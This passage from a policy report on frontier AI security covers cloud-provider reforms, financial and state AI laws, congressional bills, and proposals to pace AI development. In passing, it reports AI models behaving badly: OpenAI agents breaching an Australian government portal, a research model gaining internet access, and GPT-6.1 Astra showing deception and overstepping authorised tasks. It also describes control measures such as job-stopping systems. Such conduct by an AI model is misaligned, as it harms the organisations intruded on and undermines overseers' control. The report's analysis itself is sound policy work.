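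The experts' scores and the public record agree less about who the main threat is. The experts gave their highest score to deterring states, but the public record contains no confirmed theft of a frontier model by a state. Most of the known failures involved ordinary mistakes, suppliers, insiders or the labs' own models. Secret or undiscovered attacks could explain the difference, but deterring states would not have prevented the failure involving a contractor's faulty test environment.

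The estimates of SL3 are also only partly reassuring. SL3 should stop insiders and criminals from taking the weights, and no public case shows that it has failed to do so. But it does not cover the messages, chip designs, source code and model access that people have obtained from labs. The unauthorised users who reached Mythos Preview, for example, did not need its weights.

Framework grades do not match the incident record either. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest overall and have some of the longest lists of published incidents, while Cohere and Naver scored lowest and have not attracted similar attention. The two leaders build more capable models, attract more attackers and disclose more of what goes wrong, so their incident lists are not evidence that good policies make labs less safe. Still, a framework's score is a poor predictor of whether a lab will keep its models secure.

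## Laws for labs and cloud providers, and proposals to slow development

The Cyber Safety Review Board made 25 recommendations after investigating the theft of Microsoft's signing key. A few concern Microsoft alone, but most apply to every large cloud provider or to the US government.

### What the board wanted cloud providers to change

The board listed eight technical practices that would have helped to prevent, limit or reveal the 2023 intrusion. At least one major provider already used each of them. They include:

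- replacing signing keys automatically and often, for instance every month
- giving each customer a separate key, so that a stolen key opens only one tenant
- recording every token the provider issues and rejecting any token that is not on record
- tying a token to one request or session, so that a thief cannot reuse it
- keeping keys in isolated systems
- checking tokens with the same software in every service

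A record of issued tokens protects only the provider's own services, so a thief with a stolen key could still enter other companies' applications that rely on the provider's login system.

The board also wanted providers to record all access to signing keys and keep the records for at least two years after a key expires. Customers should get free logs of all access to their business data, including access by the provider's own staff, and the provider should keep these logs for six months by default. Six months of logs would probably have shown whether the 2023 email theft began before 15 May. Microsoft normally kept logs for only 30 days, which was too short to show this.

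The board asked providers to report suspected state attacks to the US government even when no law requires it. It also asked them to admit what they do not yet know, correct false statements promptly and publish every flaw, including those that customers do not have to fix.

Warnings also have to reach victims, and in 2023 some people dismissed Microsoft's messages as spam. The board proposed an alert like the "amber alerts" American phones display when a child is abducted. The phone's operating system would show the alert, making it easier to distinguish from a fraudulent email. For officials and other sensitive targets, the provider should check that the warning arrived.

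The last recommendations concern FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use. The board wanted FedRAMP to re-examine old approvals and hold special expert reviews of services whose failure would do the most damage. The results would help decide whether a service kept its approval. This could be a strong incentive, since a provider that lost approval would lose federal customers.

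Microsoft has adopted several of the recommendations, including free logs, automatic key replacement and the publication of cloud flaws. The government has made less visible progress. Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms* reported that CISA planned to convene the major providers to act on the report. The board had also asked CISA to check every year which practices each provider used, publish the results and name any company that refused to answer. CISA does not appear to have published such a check, and it has since cut nearly a third of its staff, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). Customers therefore still depend mostly on what providers say about themselves.

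### What became of the board

In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes a memo in which the acting homeland security secretary gave "eliminating the misuse of resources" as the reason. The Department of Homeland Security also dismissed the members of its other advisory boards, including one on AI safety and security, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

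The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, an espionage campaign against telephone companies that American officials attribute to China. More than four months later, four senators asked the department to restore the board (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*). Greene's *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (September 2025) called the board vital to American cybersecurity and suggested improving on its original design.

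The loss of the board limits what anyone can learn from a breach. Its report is the only detailed public investigation of a break-in at a hyperscale provider that drew on victims and rival companies as well as the provider itself. For the Azure API Management and Entra Connect Health breaches of November 2026, the public has little more than Microsoft's account and its customers' notices.

Members of Congress have proposed replacements. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in September 2026. It would create a board of five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and investigate near misses, but would not assign legal blame. The old board relied on voluntary cooperation, and its members had other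 jobs in government and industry.

Markey's board would review attacks led by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so it might not cover a repeat of the 2023 intrusion, which human spies carried out. It is also unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face would qualify, since the company is not obviously critical infrastructure. In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Twenty-two months after the dismissals, the United States still had no working replacement.

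### How financial regulators oversee cloud companies

Europe has gone further, but only for finance. Regulators traditionally supervised banks and left them to manage their own suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and a similar British regime let regulators supervise the most important technology suppliers directly.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| First list | November 2025 | July 2026 |
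| Providers | 19 | 4 |
| Overseers | Three EU financial supervisory authorities | Bank of England, Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority |
| Main tools | Demands for information, inspections and recommendations | Binding rules, resilience tests, self-assessments and incident reports |

The EU authorities built their list from registers in which financial firms must record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The registers show which firms depend on which suppliers, information that insurers often lack. The authorities then applied four criteria: how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether they use it for critical work and how hard it would be to replace. The list covers hyperscale providers, data centre operators, network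 companies and makers of financial software, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

Britain designated the regional arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as its first critical third parties, and oversight began on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The designations came 18 months after the regime took effect in January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the October 2025 cloud outage as evidence of how much British finance depends on a few suppliers. The four companies must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026)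 says more designations are expected.

Both regimes have weak sanctions for poor security. Under DORA, the overseer can impose a daily penalty on a provider that withholds information or obstructs an inspection. The penalty can reach 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover and run for up to six months. For a provider with annual turnover of $100 billion, that is up to about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million in all. The overseer can't penalise a provider for rejecting a security recommendation, but as a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using that provider. British regulators can criticise a provider publicly or bar it from serving financial firms, but they cannot fine it.

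A ban is hard to use against the companies these regimes supervise. Regulators designate a provider because banks could not easily replace it, so forcing banks to leave it could cause the disruption regulators want to prevent. Google Cloud welcomed its EU designation and Amazon said it had been preparing for it, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*.

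Neither list includes any frontier AI lab. Both also omit CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, whose failures in 2024 and 2025 interrupted thousands of businesses. Hospitals and labs that rent from Amazon may benefit if Amazon improves its systems for banks, but under these rules no regulator examines Amazon on their behalf.

### What the laws on frontier labs require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires these developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It does not require an outside audit.

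New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so publicity and lawsuits probably matter more to a lab than the fine.

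Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two laws and also takes effect in January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits don't begin until 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed the law. At the recent rate, the cyber time horizon would grow 14-fold over those 18 months.

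None of the three laws sets a minimum security level. A lab could comply by promising to stop only amateur attackers and describing its measures accurately. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. That makes the promise more credible, but it also gives the lab's lawyers a reason to keep it vague. An audit has the same weakness if the auditor only checks whether a lab follows its own framework.

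The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For its most capable models, a signatory must name the types of attacker its security should stop, including outside criminals and insiders, and put measures in place to stop them. In many cases, it must also let independent evaluators test these models. Signatories must file a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days, and of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

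Each signatory still sets much of its own security goal, and the code does not require the protection against a state's top-priority operations that SL5 is meant to provide. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from them. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

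All four sets of rules apply to companies that develop frontier models, so they do little about suppliers such as Fireworks AI and Mixpanel, through which many breaches have spread.

### Reporting deadlines and recent incidents

Reporting deadlines usually start when an incident is discovered. In several recent cases, most of the delay came before discovery or was not covered by the law.

| Incident in 2026 | From intrusion to discovery | From discovery to disclosure |
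|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 8 to 9 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI's agents at an Australian government website | About 1 to 3 months | 10 to 40 days |
| Second intrusion at Fireworks AI | Same day | 13 days until it warned Notion about customer data |

For Hugging Face, the table shows the time from the break-in to the day OpenAI linked it to its own models. A 72-hour reporting rule would have made no difference, because OpenAI did not know what it had to report until that day.

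In the Australian case, by contrast, a 72-hour reporting rule that covered the incident would have alerted the government sooner, while a 15-day rule might not have. Johnson reports that OpenAI's agents breached a Services Australia statistics portal in June and that OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government heard on 10 September, when OpenAI sent its findings to a general inbox. Even if OpenAI learned of the breach on 31 August, it took ten days to tell the government.

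But the state laws would probably not have helped Australia directly, because labs report to state officials, who have no general duty to warn each victim. California also defines a critical safety incident narrowly, counting the theft of weights or a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. A spy could copy a lab's most valuable model without triggering a report on those grounds. The narrow definition also helps explain why California's law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

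Even New York's 72-hour deadline is long compared with an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the hardest British test network in little more than five hours. An equally fast intruder could complete 13 such attacks in a row within 72 hours, or 67 within 15 days. Reports to a state therefore cannot stop an attack in progress. They can warn other organisations about a method and give investigators better records, but only if officials pass the information on.

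### Bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law for frontier labs. In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a broad draft, the Great American AI Act. It combined transparency, incident reports and independent checks with a three-year override of state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI had published its own proposal that week, a day after a White House order on AI security.

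Seven weeks later, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a more specific bill, the FRONTIER Act. It shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would also create a public register of frontier developers and require a yearly report on whether auditors remain independent of the labs they audit.

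The bill would fill two gaps in the state laws. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), unauthorised access to model weights would count as a critical safety incident even if no one was hurt. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the organisations that verify them, with 180 days to write each set of rules. The Commerce Department could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*.

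LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, where it has been since it was introduced on 23 July. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not manage to introduce a bill before the election.

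President Trump's opposition is part of the reason, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but to enact laws they will still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Bills that do not pass by early January will lapse with the old Congress, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. AI safety attracts some interest in both parties. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House group on the issue are Republicans.

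Congress also has to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to exchange information about attacks. Starks reports that the law will otherwise expire on 11 December. Experts ranked sharing threat intelligence among the most important projects for AI security. If the law lapsed, protection would get worse even if the technology stayed the same.

Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the director of national intelligence in November that the country's defences "are not keeping pace", mainly because organisations can need weeks or months to test and install patches (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). A law on frontier labs would not make those organisations patch faster, which is one argument for slowing AI development until they can catch up.

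### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signers at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the blogger Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

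The signers asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Such tools might include ways to check how much computing power a lab is using for training, or whether it is letting a model do its research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers did not ask for a pause.

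Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each lab does best by racing whatever its rivals do, so seeing them stop would not persuade it to stop. Changing the outcome would require a penalty for racing. If labs would rather pause as long as their rivals do too, as in some of the race models, reliable monitoring could be enough. The letter's emphasis on technical tools makes more sense if many labs have this preference. The signers' request for those tools is some evidence that labs do, but the signers are employees and do not decide what their companies do.

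The government had already shown that it could restrict models without a new law. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions limited who could use the models but did not stop the labs from training the next ones, which was the signers' concern.

### Amodei's waiting period and the charge of regulatory capture

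Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier labs would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A lab that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

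The 60-day wait addresses a weakness in rules that apply only at release: a lab that has automated much of its research can gain a great deal from a model it never releases. Companies in Edgescan's data took an average of 55 days to repair a serious flaw in 2025, so the wait could give defenders time for roughly one round of repairs, provided they get access to the model, or to the flaws it has found, at the start. If the lab keeps the model to itself, outside defenders gain little except time before its successor arrives.

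A 90-day wait would help a lab complete tests and repair particular faults, but it is too short to build shielded data centres or vet a workforce. The SL5 draft aims to let a lab activate that level within six months, and only after years of preparation.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules to serve itself, often by imposing costs that smaller rivals cannot afford. Dickinson had a similar worry about technology law in general. The charge is plausible because Anthropic has money to comply and would help write the rules. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill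 after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government would have had to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before it could block a model.

The November plan would also restrict Anthropic, and a power to block training would affect the richest labs most because they train the most powerful models. Whether the plan amounted to regulatory capture would depend on details such as who appoints and pays the evaluators and how small a developer must be to be exempt. Sacks's objection is a reason for Congress to write those details without relying on Anthropic, but it does not show that a waiting period would fail.

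### OpenAI's evolving limits and how to measure them

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a lab could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

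An agreed limit needs a number that every lab can measure. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

1. The model reads a text one piece at a time and gives a probability for every possible next piece.
2. The tester notes the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next.
3. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gave the right answer a probability of 1/4 once and 1/16 once, the geometric mean is 1/8 and the perplexity is 8.

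Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and has no fixed set of tasks that models can finish, unlike Britain's hacking tests, which are now largely too easy for the best models. Labs would still have to agree on the test text and adjust for the different ways their models split it into pieces.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a perplexity limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, which can make it much better at those tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A lab at its perplexity limit could therefore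 keep making a model better at hacking.

AISI's results support this objection. The 4.7-month doubling time is measured from the first models that reasoned at length, and labs relied heavily on reinforcement learning to produce that ability. A limit on perplexity alone could have missed much of the growth in hacking skill that followed.

Perplexity could still be useful as one of several measures, especially for detecting a large new training run. A limit that combined it with computing use and tests of dangerous skills would be harder to game but also harder to negotiate. Someone would then have to judge whether a lab's safeguards were adequate, and labs have so far set most of those standards themselves.

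### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI has paused some of its work several times. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

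OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

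This is good evidence that a leading lab can stop in the middle of a race. No law is known to have forced these decisions, although OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident. The company also had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers would not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

The pauses were short and required little sacrifice compared with a longer slowdown. Together they lasted about 25 days. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon for hacking tasks grows only about 13% in that period, so even a complete halt in progress would have prevented only that much growth. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI was without a new flagship for perhaps a month longer than planned. Nothing in this record shows that the company would accept a year's delay or give up its lead.

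OpenAI also knew when it could start again. In September, it had to contain a model that had reached the internet, an engineering problem with a recognisable end. A pause "until safeguards are ready" is harder to end, because experts disagree about which safeguards would be enough. Staff, investors and customers would press harder for a looser standard the longer the pause lasted.

No rival is publicly known to have stopped at the same time. A joint pause would need an agreement on which work to halt, a way for each lab to verify the others, and a response to anyone who cheated. Competition law may also make American companies wary of agreeing to hold back products, which is another reason to involve the government. Foreign developers limit how long a purely American pause could last. If the best freely downloadable models are less than a year behind, a one-year pause could let them catch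 up.

An outside inspector could confirm that a lab had stopped a training run without copying any code or seeing new techniques. Labs could then check on one another while keeping their secrets from spies. OpenAI's system for stopping jobs could help if inspectors could read its records, but only OpenAI currently decides when to stop jobs and when to resume them.
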